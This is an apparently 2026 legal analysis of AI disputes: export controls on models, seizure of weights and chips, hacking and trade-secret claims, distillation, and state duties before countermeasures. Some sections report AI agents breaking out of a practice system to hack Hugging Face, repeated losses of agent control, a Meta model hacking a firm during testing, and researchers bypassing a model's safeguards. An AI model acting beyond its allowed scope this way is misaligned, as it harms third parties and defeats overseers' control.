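On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

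Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

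The order's basis in American law was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users receive answers, never the weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic releases the model's technology to them. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order was easier to defend under international law, because the United States was regulating a company on its own territory and foreign users have no general right to buy an American service.

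Blocking access differs from seizure because the government acquires nothing. Anthropic kept its weights, chips and business, and could resume service the day after the controls ended. If the government had taken the weights, it could have run the model for its own purposes and kept a copy after the dispute ended. A block can still become an indirect expropriation if it lasts long enough to make a business worthless, but 18 days is far too short.

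A block also works only while the state can reach the machines that run the model. It can work on models kept on a company's own servers, as Anthropic showed when it cut off users around the world within hours. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can function only where physical chokepoints exist, which is too pessimistic about such models but right about weights that have already left the country. State A could forbid companies at home to offer State B's model, but it could not switch the model off in B.

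### State immunity

If a state seized a company's property, the company might sue that state in another country's courts or try to take its assets in return. State immunity limits both options. Most countries let people sue a foreign state over its business dealings but not over its acts of government, and a seizure by customs officers is an act of government. The United States makes an exception for some property taken in breach of international law, if the case has a commercial link to the country.

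Even a company that wins a judgment may find little to collect. Courts generally may not seize property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, and military property has especially strong protection. In 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship at the request of one of Argentina's creditors, and an international tribunal ordered its release. A's military computers in B would have similar protection. The commercial assets of a company owned by A might not, but they usually belong to the company rather than A, so A's creditors could seldom take them.

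### Seizure in war and occupation

In war, a state may keep movable property of the enemy government that its forces capture on the battlefield, and it owes no payment for this war booty. A captured military server would count as booty, and the capturing state's forces could use the model weights stored on it.

Private property has more protection than state property. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid pillage and bar an occupying army from confiscating private property. The army may requisition goods for its own needs, in proportion to the country's resources, if it pays or gives a receipt. It may also seize private munitions and equipment for transport or transmitting news, but must return them and pay compensation when peace comes. Network equipment in a data centre fits the last category fairly well. The chips that train a model are harder to classify, and shipping them home for the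 occupier's own AI industry does not serve the needs of the occupation.

In 1956, a court in Singapore considered Japan's seizure of oilfields in the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War. It held that crude oil still in the ground was not a munition of war, because somebody had to extract and refine it first. By the same reasoning, the weights of a half-trained model are not munitions merely because B's army might use the completed model. But the regulations assume that taking something deprives its owner of it, and they do not clearly cover an occupier who copies the weights and leaves the originals.

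A has wider powers at home and at sea. States at war have often taken over enemy companies on their own territory. In 1918 the United States sold the German company Bayer's American business, including its rights to the name Aspirin. At sea, A may capture B's merchant ships and the enemy goods on board. It may also take chips from a neutral ship if they are contraband bound for B, though a prize court must confirm the capture.

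### The chips in State A's port

A and B are at peace, so A has to rely on its ordinary law and its treaties. Its safest course is to hold the chips under an existing export licensing law. This would be no more than an unfriendly act unless A has promised B free passage for its goods.

A has probably broken international trade rules if both states belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules protect goods in transit. A would then need the security exception. That exception covers emergencies in international relations, which would be hard to show between two states at peace, but it also covers goods intended to supply a military establishment. The company sells to B's armed forces, so A has an arguable case. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled that it could review such claims, though it gave governments considerable freedom to define their own security interests.

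Requisition is riskier because A would have to pay a fair price and show a public need, such as a shortage of chips for its own forces. Taking the chips without payment would be unlawful unless the company had smuggled them or broken some other law that provides for forfeiture. The company would probably have no investment treaty claim, because goods that merely pass through a port are not normally an investment. The company would have to sue in A's courts, and B could take up its claim if those courts gave no remedy.

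A also needs to check who owns the chips. The company has ordered them, but under the contract the seller may own them until delivery. If the seller is from State C, A would be taking property from C's company. If B's government has bought the chips for its armed forces, A's courts are not allowed to seize them to satisfy a claim against B. It is less clear whether A's customs officers could take them. A similar question arose over the papers in Collaery's office, and the Court did not answer it.

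If A broke a transit agreement, it could hardly plead necessity, because holding the chips would not stop the current run. A might instead offer to release the chips if B gave assurances about the model. B could call this coercion, but in *Nicaragua* the Court did not treat even a full trade embargo as a prohibited intervention.

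## Judging hostile acts between AI companies

Suppose a competing developer, not State A's government, copies the half-trained weights of the company in State B. The bans on force, intervention and violating sovereignty bind states, not companies, so national law governs the case unless a state is responsible for what the competitor did. More than one country may then claim the right to judge it.

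National law is often clearer than international law about the same act. Governments disagree about whether copying weights from a foreign server violates sovereignty, but in most countries breaking into the server to copy them is plainly a crime.

### Entering, damaging and copying

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A congressional research primer on the FAS website lists seven categories of offence, including unauthorised access to obtain information, commit fraud or cause damage. A competitor that breaks into a rival's systems and copies a model's weights has obtained information without authorisation, even if it never runs the model.

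Under the U.S. Code (2014), the seriousness of a computer damage offence depends largely on intent. The most serious offence is knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage with it. Deliberately breaking in and then causing damage, whether recklessly or not, is a lesser offence. Sentences range from up to a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage kills someone. Damage includes any impairment of the integrity of data, so a competitor that broke in and corrupted training data could face charges before any flaw appeared in the model.

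The victim can also sue, but usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. According to the text of the Act on CustomsMobile, it must sue within two years of the hostile act or of discovering the damage, and it cannot sue over negligently designed software.

The Act is much less useful against insiders. In 2021 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a police officer who had searched a number-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, and the Court held that his bad motive did not make the access unauthorised. An engineer who takes files she is allowed to open and carries them to a competitor probably does not break the Act.

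A competitor who takes a rival's model weights may well break trade secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Weights on a guarded server easily qualify as trade secrets because they are valuable and their owner takes care to hide them, but published weights do not. The competitor must also have acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly. Theft and misrepresentation are improper, but working out a secret by studying a product is lawful.

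Hiring a rival's former employee does not by itself make a company liable for confidential information the employee took. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case without letting xAI amend its complaint again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

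Contract law helps only against someone who has made a promise, such as an employee, a supplier or a customer. Tort law covers wrongs between people who may have no contract, but it has limits too. In 2003 California's supreme court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. A trespass claim over copied model weights would fail for the same reason.

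### What the victim may do

Inside its own network, the victim can record what the intruder does, cut off the connection, change its credentials and plant decoys. It generally may not enter the intruder's systems. Suppose the company in B traces its weights to a competitor's server. Logging in and deleting them would itself be a computer crime under a law like the American one, since the Act makes no exception for self-defence or for recovering stolen property. The server might also belong to an innocent third party, as several of the accounts used in the Hugging Face break-in did.

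Courts can authorise some actions that a victim may not take alone. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) describes how Microsoft has used civil suits since 2011 to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Such an operation is lawful with a judge's permission but can still harm uninvolved parties. The one against the Citadel botnet in 2013 did, and critics objected.

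### American proposals to license private hacking

In a March 2026 strategy, the White House promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. IR Global points out that a strategy document cannot amend a criminal statute. Later proposals would exempt particular companies, and differ in who chooses the target and who keeps the proceeds.

The oldest idea is the letter of marque, a government commission that let private ships attack and capture enemy vessels. The United States last issued such letters in the War of 1812. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive them against foreign scam centres (Combs, 2026, *Modern-day privateers*). A broader bill by Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett would let licensed hackers disrupt foreign threats, seize their assets and keep a percentage of what they seize. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing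 American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* reports that it went to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. In July 2026, a Senate committee approved a pilot programme for private-sector hacking (Waterman, 2026, *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*).

On August 12, 2026, without a new statute, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hacking groups under federal oversight, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Press coverage soon called the participants "cyber privateers", as Hardy (2026) notes in *Missed the Marque*, but they would be closer to contractors. According to MTPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), the government picks the targets, and each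 company signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and sets aside $1 million in case it fails to meet its obligations. The memorandum did not change the hacking laws, but it gave the two departments two months to resolve some of the open legal questions.

None of this lets a developer attack a rival on its own initiative. The August programme targets criminal groups, and a competing AI company is not obviously one. The Lee and Burchett bill is broader, because its targets include any foreign "individual, group or entity" that the president holds responsible for cyberattacks on Americans or their assets. If a president decided that a foreign developer's conduct was a cyberattack, an American competitor could apply for a licence to disrupt it.

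The licence would protect the company only at home. Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026) cites Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, who says operations abroad will almost certainly break local laws. A licence could also make the United States responsible for the operation, especially if the government selected the target and hired the hacker.

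### Having a rival's copy seized

A company that wants a stolen copy taken out of a competitor's hands can ask an American court for a civil seizure order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The application is *ex parte*, which means that the judge hears only the applicant and the other side learns of the order when federal officers arrive. The statute reserves this for "extraordinary circumstances". The applicant has to convince the judge that:

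- an ordinary court order would not work, because the other side would evade or ignore it
- immediate and irreparable injury will follow without a seizure
- that injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties
- the applicant is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the other side took it by improper means
- the other side actually has the material, and would destroy, move or hide it if warned

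The applicant must also describe what the officers should take and, as far as possible, where it is, and must not have publicised the request. Fisher Phillips' *The Seizure Provisions of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that seized material goes straight to the court and that the applicant cannot see it until both sides have had a chance to speak. The hearing must take place within seven days of the order, not of the seizure. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can claim damages, including lost profits.

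Judges seldom grant seizure orders. The main reason, according to Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), is that the Act allows a seizure only where an ordinary temporary restraining order would be inadequate, and judges can already do a great deal with a restraining order. In one of the first cases, a ferry company accused its former chief executive of hijacking its negotiations with a casino in the Bahamas, and the court refused to order a seizure.

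The procedure is also slow for catching thieves. The law firm Finnegan (2020) compared the time from application to order in seven successful cases. Judges took one day in the fastest case, two days in the next, about five to seven days in four others, and three weeks in the slowest. Finnegan concluded that even a day is probably too long to stop a thief on the way to the airport, and that the police remain the better remedy. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can send it abroad over the internet without traveling.

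A developer would therefore have the most success against a departing engineer with a drive at home. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to stress a defendant's computer skills, which make it easier to hide or spread the material. Every AI company has such skills, but a judge may assume that an established company with offices and lawyers will obey an ordinary order. The weights might also be on servers used by thousands of customers, and officers could hardly remove those servers without harming third parties. American officers also cannot seize another copy that the competitor keeps abroad.

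### Distillation

The largest dispute between AI companies is over distillation rather than a break-in. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when Chinese competitors distill theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get around its restrictions. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based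 Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if true, this allegation would not make China responsible for the campaigns, because awareness is far short of instructions or control.

China rejected the claims and warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The word may not have its technical meaning here, since Beijing also uses it for lawful retaliation. DeepSeek had already given a narrower answer in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models,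 though its training data came from the web and so included some text written by other AI systems. Computer Weekly adds that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission. That accusation is not a defence to a breach of contract, but it weakens the companies' claim to sympathy.

The public evidence does not settle how much distillation matters. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' advisory measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. A court would need such a measure to calculate damages.

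A developer's clearest claim is for breach of contract. American developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models, and the advisory describes the conduct as a violation of those terms. Breaking a website's terms is probably not a computer crime by itself. The criminal case is stronger against a user who returns under a false name after the developer has blocked them. The fraud offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act excludes someone who obtains only computer use worth $5,000 or less in a year, but 16 million exchanges would cost far more than that.

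Trade secret law is less promising, since anyone may learn from a product that is on sale. The developers' best precedent is a 2020 federal appeals court case about a competitor that used software to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get a quote for free, but the court held that taking so many of them that way might still be improper. A developer could also point to the model reasoning it hides from customers, which the agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting. Copyright is of little help, because American law does not protect text that a machine wrote on its own.

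| How the competitor gets the answers | Best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It opens accounts under false names | Breach of contract, possibly computer fraud | Proving who was behind the accounts |
| It buys access through a reseller | Breach of contract by the reseller | The developer may have no contract with the competitor |
| It buys records of conversations from other customers | Breach of contract by those customers | Finding them, and they often own the answers |
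| It collects answers that users posted online | Probably none | The material is public |

Martindale thinks direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to detect. The law is also weaker against such purchases, because each intermediary further separates the competitor from the promise it allegedly broke.

An American developer that wins a case against a Chinese rival in a US court may struggle to enforce the judgment in China. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but guidance from the Supreme People's Court excludes intellectual property and unfair competition cases, including those about trade secrets, from its general rules on recognising foreign judgments. Gathering evidence is also difficult, because China's Data Security Law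 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

Motorola Solutions had a much better case than most victims of distillation would have. It sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, after engineers left Motorola's Malaysian office for Hytera and took thousands of confidential files with them. A Chicago jury awarded Motorola $765 million in 2020, and an appeals court held in 2024 that the Defend Trade Secrets Act could apply to sales abroad because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Lower awards and years of further litigation followed. Motorola had leverage because Hytera sold radios in the United States. Alibaba also has business and investors there, but a small laboratory that gives its weights away might have no assets that an American court could seize.

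An import ban would not fill the gap, because a model arrives as a file and the US International Trade Commission can block only physical goods. In 2011 an appeals court let the Commission block railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with stolen secrets, but in 2015 the same court held that the Commission's power does not cover files sent over the internet.

### When nobody ordered the break-in

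Most hacking offences require that a person intended to gain access. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose the target, although their instructions confined them to a practice system. A prosecutor would have to argue that OpenAI's staff knew enough from the earlier escapes to have intended the access or deliberately ignored it. That argument is possible but difficult, and showing carelessness alone would not be enough.

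Civil claims are easier to pursue. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on this section when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing others to access them, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

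The new section removes an excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the state's hacking law requires. OpenAI may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

LASST must also explain why it may sue over a break-in at Hugging Face. It claims that it had to divert resources from its normal work in order to educate regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending was not merely preparation for the lawsuit. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim, but it is not involved in the case, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. It has until July 2028 to sue under the federal Act. It could also sue for negligence, citing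 the warnings OpenAI had missed, though courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss.

State governments do not need to show that they lost anything. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. His complaint alleges misleading statements about safety as well as unauthorised access, so part of it could succeed even if no human intended the break-ins. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents have not all been confirmed as attacks. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, each defendant would owe about $200,000, so OpenAI has more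 to fear from an order to change its testing or give up profits.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has dealt constructively with his office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

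Two other cases seek to stop development itself. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI company on November 12 to freeze work on advanced AI that can escape human control. A judge may be more willing to order better containment than to halt an industry over harm that has not yet happened.

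The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. It took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. By mid-October it had sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation and can only order it to change its conduct. The break-ins mainly hurt other organisations, so the FTC may find it easier to prove that a company made misleading promises to its customers.

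The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to treating AI agents as people. He argued in September that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This reasoning is sound when a company orders an attack. But OpenAI's agents did something nobody had told them to do, and a rule for that case has to specify how much care the company owed before switching them on.

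It also has to specify which company owed it. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test, and that Meta blamed Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, for leaving the model connected to the internet. Meta and Irregular can agree by contract which of them pays in the end, but their agreement would not bind the hacked company, which could sue both.

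## Existing duties to seek settlement before coercion

A court in California can make OpenAI answer a lawsuit without its consent, but no court can do that to State A or State B unless the state has consented. International law still requires states to try to settle their disputes peacefully, sometimes before they put any pressure on each other. These duties leave states a lot of discretion, though, and the most detailed one applies to the victim of sabotage, not to the state considering it.

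### The Charter's duty to settle disputes peacefully

Article 2(3) of the UN Charter requires members to settle international disputes by peaceful means, without endangering peace, security or justice. Article 33, in *Chapter VI*, covers disputes that are likely to endanger international peace if they continue. The parties to such a dispute must "first of all" seek a solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional organisations or other peaceful means of their choice. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) confirms that both provisions can apply to what states do online.

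Because the parties choose the means of settlement, neither can impose one on the other. In 2018 the International Court of Justice rejected Bolivia's claim that Chile had to negotiate over access to the sea, and found that Article 2(3) of the UN Charter does not require any specific method, including negotiation. If A and B agree to talk, the talks must be meaningful. The Court said in 1969 that a state fails this test if it insists on its own position without considering any change to it. But the two states need not reach an agreement, and the Charter sets no deadline for trying.

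States also argue about which forum should take up a dispute first. When Cuba complained to the Security Council about the United States in July 1960, the Americans wanted the Organization of American States to handle the complaint, and the Council postponed its discussion. The United Nations' *Article 33*, a record of the Council's practice, lists this among several decisions on how far states must seek a settlement before they turn to the Council.

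Both articles apply only if there is a dispute, and on day 60 A has told B nothing about its fears. In 2016 the Court refused to hear a case by the Marshall Islands against Britain over nuclear disarmament, because Britain could not have been aware that the Marshall Islands opposed its conduct. If A secretly corrupts the training data, it could likewise argue that no dispute existed yet, so it had nothing to settle. The 2016 case was about when the Court may hear a claim, so a judge might read "dispute" in Article 33 more broadly. Even if A's argument succeeded, the sabotage could still be unlawful under another rule.

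Failed talks do not give either state a right to use force. But a state under armed attack need not negotiate before responding, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense.

### Article 52, clause by clause

Article 52 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets out a more precise procedure, but only for countermeasures. It therefore binds B after the sabotage but does not bind A beforehand. The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). Brazil has since questioned whether the provisions on countermeasures reflect customary law.

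Under paragraph 1(a), B must first call on A to stop the wrongful act and repair the damage. Lawyers call this demand *sommation*. B need not repeat the demand if it already made it during earlier talks.

Article 52(1)(b) requires B to offer negotiations and to notify A that it has decided to take countermeasures. B can put the demand, the notice and the offer in a single letter. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, says B need not reveal which countermeasure it plans. Article 52 does not specify how many days B must wait for a reply. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* chapter says only that A should have some opportunity to respond.

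Paragraph 2 lets B skip the notice and the offer, but not the demand, if B needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. The Commission was thinking of a state that withdraws its money from the victim's banks before the victim can freeze it. B's rights include the right to take countermeasures, so B may act quickly to keep that option open. For example, if A's government had chips in a warehouse in B, a warning would give A time to ship them home. B could hardly claim the same urgency for pausing A's access to an AI service, because it could still do so a week later.

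Under paragraph 3, B may not start countermeasures, and must suspend any it has started, once A's wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. The Commission reasons that B can then ask the tribunal for interim measures, which serve much the same purpose as countermeasures. An arbitral tribunal counts only after its members have taken office, which can take a long time even if both states cooperate. The Security Council does not count because it is a political body.

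If the company brings a claim against A before an investment tribunal, that doesn't meet the second condition either, but it still restricts B. The Commission accepts countermeasures alongside such a claim only in exceptional cases. Under the main convention on investment arbitration, B may not itself pursue the company's claim, by countermeasures or otherwise, unless A disregards the award.

Paragraph 4 removes A's protection if A does not carry out the settlement procedure in good faith. Bad faith includes refusing to appear, obstructing the appointment of arbitrators, ignoring an order for interim measures and rejecting the final decision. B may then resume its countermeasures.

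Article 50 also requires a state taking countermeasures to follow any settlement procedure already in force between it and the other state. If A and B's treaty on data services has an arbitration clause, B may suspend some of the services but must still go to arbitration.

### States that reject prior notice

Britain was the first to depart openly from this procedure. In a 2018 passage reproduced in CCDCOE's *Talk:Countermeasures*, its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said Britain did not accept a duty to always give notice when responding to covert cyber intrusion. In 2021 the UK government went further, doubting that an injured state must always even call on the other state to comply, a step Article 52 requires without exception. It said a warning could expose highly sensitive capabilities and make the countermeasure useless.

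Israel also denies that states have an absolute duty to give advance notice of cyber countermeasures. It considers notice more practical in fields such as trade, where a warning lets the other state reconsider without making the countermeasure impossible. Other governments are more cautious. CCDCOE's collection of national positions, *Countermeasures*, shows that Costa Rica would drop the procedural steps when they would defeat the purpose of the response, and that Denmark accepts them in general but doubts that they are always feasible. Canada wants state practice to define notification further. Austria and the Czech Republic follow Article 52 and rely on its exception for urgency.

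*Countermeasures in Cyberspace* reports that its European and Chinese teams agreed that an injured state must demand compliance even in urgent cases, but disagreed about settlement. The European team follows the Commission in treating an offer to negotiate as normally enough. The Chinese team would require the injured state to first try to settle the dispute by some available means in all circumstances, which it considers reasonable because a state can always ask for talks. It also wants the injured state to give notice during or promptly after an urgent countermeasure, so that the other state knows what to put right.

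Britain's point about secret capabilities is a fair reason to omit the notice in some cases, which Article 52 already allows. If B warns A that it will interrupt a training run, A can disconnect the site, even if the warning doesn't say how B plans to do it. Secrecy is a weak reason to omit the demand, because "stop, and pay for the lost computing time" reveals nothing about B's methods. Without a demand, A may not know what it has to do to end the countermeasure. In a paper for Chatham House, Dias concludes that the existing customary rules continue to apply in cyberspace, despite calls for more flexibility.

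### Countermeasures while talks go on

The Commission based Article 52 largely on the award in the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the dispute over Pan Am's change of aircraft in London. On May 3, 1978, the French authorities refused to let passengers leave a Pan Am plane in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration the next day, and on May 9 it took the first steps towards banning certain French flights. France accepted arbitration in principle on May 13. The United States still issued the ban on May 31 but never put it into effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July.

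The arbitrators had to decide whether the United States should have refrained from countermeasures during negotiations. They found no rule requiring this, though they were tempted to say that negotiating states must not aggravate their dispute. They wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state that takes them before a tribunal can act must do everything in its power to speed up the arbitration, and the United States had done so.

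Once the tribunal is able to act and can protect the parties through interim measures, they lose the right to start countermeasures and may have to end existing ones. The parties may keep some of this right if the tribunal's powers are narrow.

B could therefore pause A's access to an AI service on day 62 while diplomats from both states are meeting. Offering arbitration on the same day would strengthen B's position. The award gives less support for measures that B cannot undo, such as publishing weights, because it concerned a ban that could be reversed, and France's airline could have resumed its flights as soon as the ban ended. It is also unclear how much the American pressure achieved, since France had agreed to arbitrate 18 days before the Americans issued their order.

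### Debts, war and trade

States have sometimes accepted stricter duties. One arose from the blockade of Venezuela that Britain, Germany and Italy began in December 1902, partly to collect debts owed to their citizens. Arbitrators decided in 1904 that Venezuela had to pay the blockading powers before paying creditors that had not used force, which rewarded the use of force. Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, wanted states to stop collecting public debts by force altogether. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the American delegate Horace Porter secured a narrower rule.

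The Drago-Porter Convention, whose text the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes, bars armed force to recover contract debts that one government claims from another on behalf of its citizens. The debtor loses this protection if it refuses or ignores an offer of arbitration, prevents agreement on the terms of the arbitration, or does not obey the award. This gave both sides a reason to arbitrate, since the creditor could not lawfully use force without first offering arbitration and the debtor risked force if it refused.

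The exception also made the convention unpopular, because it implied that force was acceptable against a debtor that refused arbitration. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the limitation of the employment of force* (1907) lists Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Colombia as having signed without ratifying. European navies largely stopped collecting debts in Latin America, but the convention may not have been the reason, since the United States opposed European intervention there anyway. The convention also did little for countries that the United States occupied. In 1915 the United States landed troops in Haiti, citing disorder, and took over the country's customs revenue.

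The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, applied a waiting period to war in general. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, members had to submit any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" to arbitration, a court or the League's Council. They could not go to war until three months after the ruling or the Council's report. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last nine months. If the Council members not involved in the dispute could not agree on a report, states were free to act after the three months.

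Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925 after a shooting on the border. The Council told both sides to cease fire and withdraw, and they did so within days. Greece later paid compensation. But Greece was a small state, and the great powers on the Council agreed with one another. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, it avoided calling the operation a war, and Article 12 restrained only war. In 1935 arbitrators ruled on a clash between Italian and Ethiopian forces at Walwal, and Italy invaded Ethiopia one month later. The Council found that Italy had violated Article 12, and members imposed sanctions, but the sanctions excluded oil, and Italy conquered Ethiopia.

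The strictest of these duties, which is still in force, binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member that believes another has broken the trade rules may not decide this for itself and retaliate. It must first ask for consultations, which normally last 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases. A panel then has six to nine months to rule, and an appeal should take at most 90 days. The losing side gets a reasonable period to comply, often up to 15 months. The winner can ask the members for permission to retaliate only after that period, and they grant it unless all of them object. There is no exception for urgent retaliation. The Commission treats this system as a special regime that can displace the general law on countermeasures.

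For years, large WTO members mostly waited for authorisation before retaliating. The United States complained about European subsidies for Airbus in 2004 and did not get permission to retaliate until October 2019, with a limit of about $7.5 billion a year, according to Third World Network. But in March 1999, during a dispute over bananas, the United States required new financial guarantees on some European imports about seven weeks before the WTO authorised retaliation. A panel found in 2000 that the United States had acted too early.

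The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States accused it of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can still appeal, and while the appeal goes unheard, the ruling doesn't become binding and the winner doesn't get permission to retaliate. The United States appealed in this way in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its 2018 tariffs on China. It had imposed those tariffs over forced technology transfer and the theft of trade secrets, the kind of complaint that AI developers now make. China hadn't waited for a ruling either, and retaliated on the day the first tariffs took effect. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeal procedure without the United States.

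| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Exception | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drago-Porter Convention, 1907 | Force to collect contract debts from a government | None | The debtor refuses arbitration, blocks it or ignores the award | Such naval action became rare in Latin America, perhaps for other reasons |
| League Covenant, Article 12 | War over a dispute likely to lead to a rupture | Three months after a ruling or report; six months for the Council to report | The Council cannot agree on a report | Worked against Greece in 1925, failed against Japan and Italy |
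| WTO rules, since 1995 | Retaliation for a breach of trade rules | Usually two years or more | None for urgency | Mostly held until the late 2010s, much weaker without an appeal body |

### Whether an AI dispute meets the same conditions

These duties held best when everyone could see what the parties were doing. A tariff appears in an official gazette, and Bulgaria knew whose troops had crossed its border. It also helped if the complaining state could wait without losing what it wanted to protect. A creditor could still collect its money after an arbitration, and an aircraft maker could survive years of subsidies to its competitor, although WTO retaliation does not make up for past losses. There also had to be a body that could rule on the dispute. Finally, the more powerful side had to value the arrangement more than a quick result, whereas Italy wanted Ethiopia more than good relations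 with the League.

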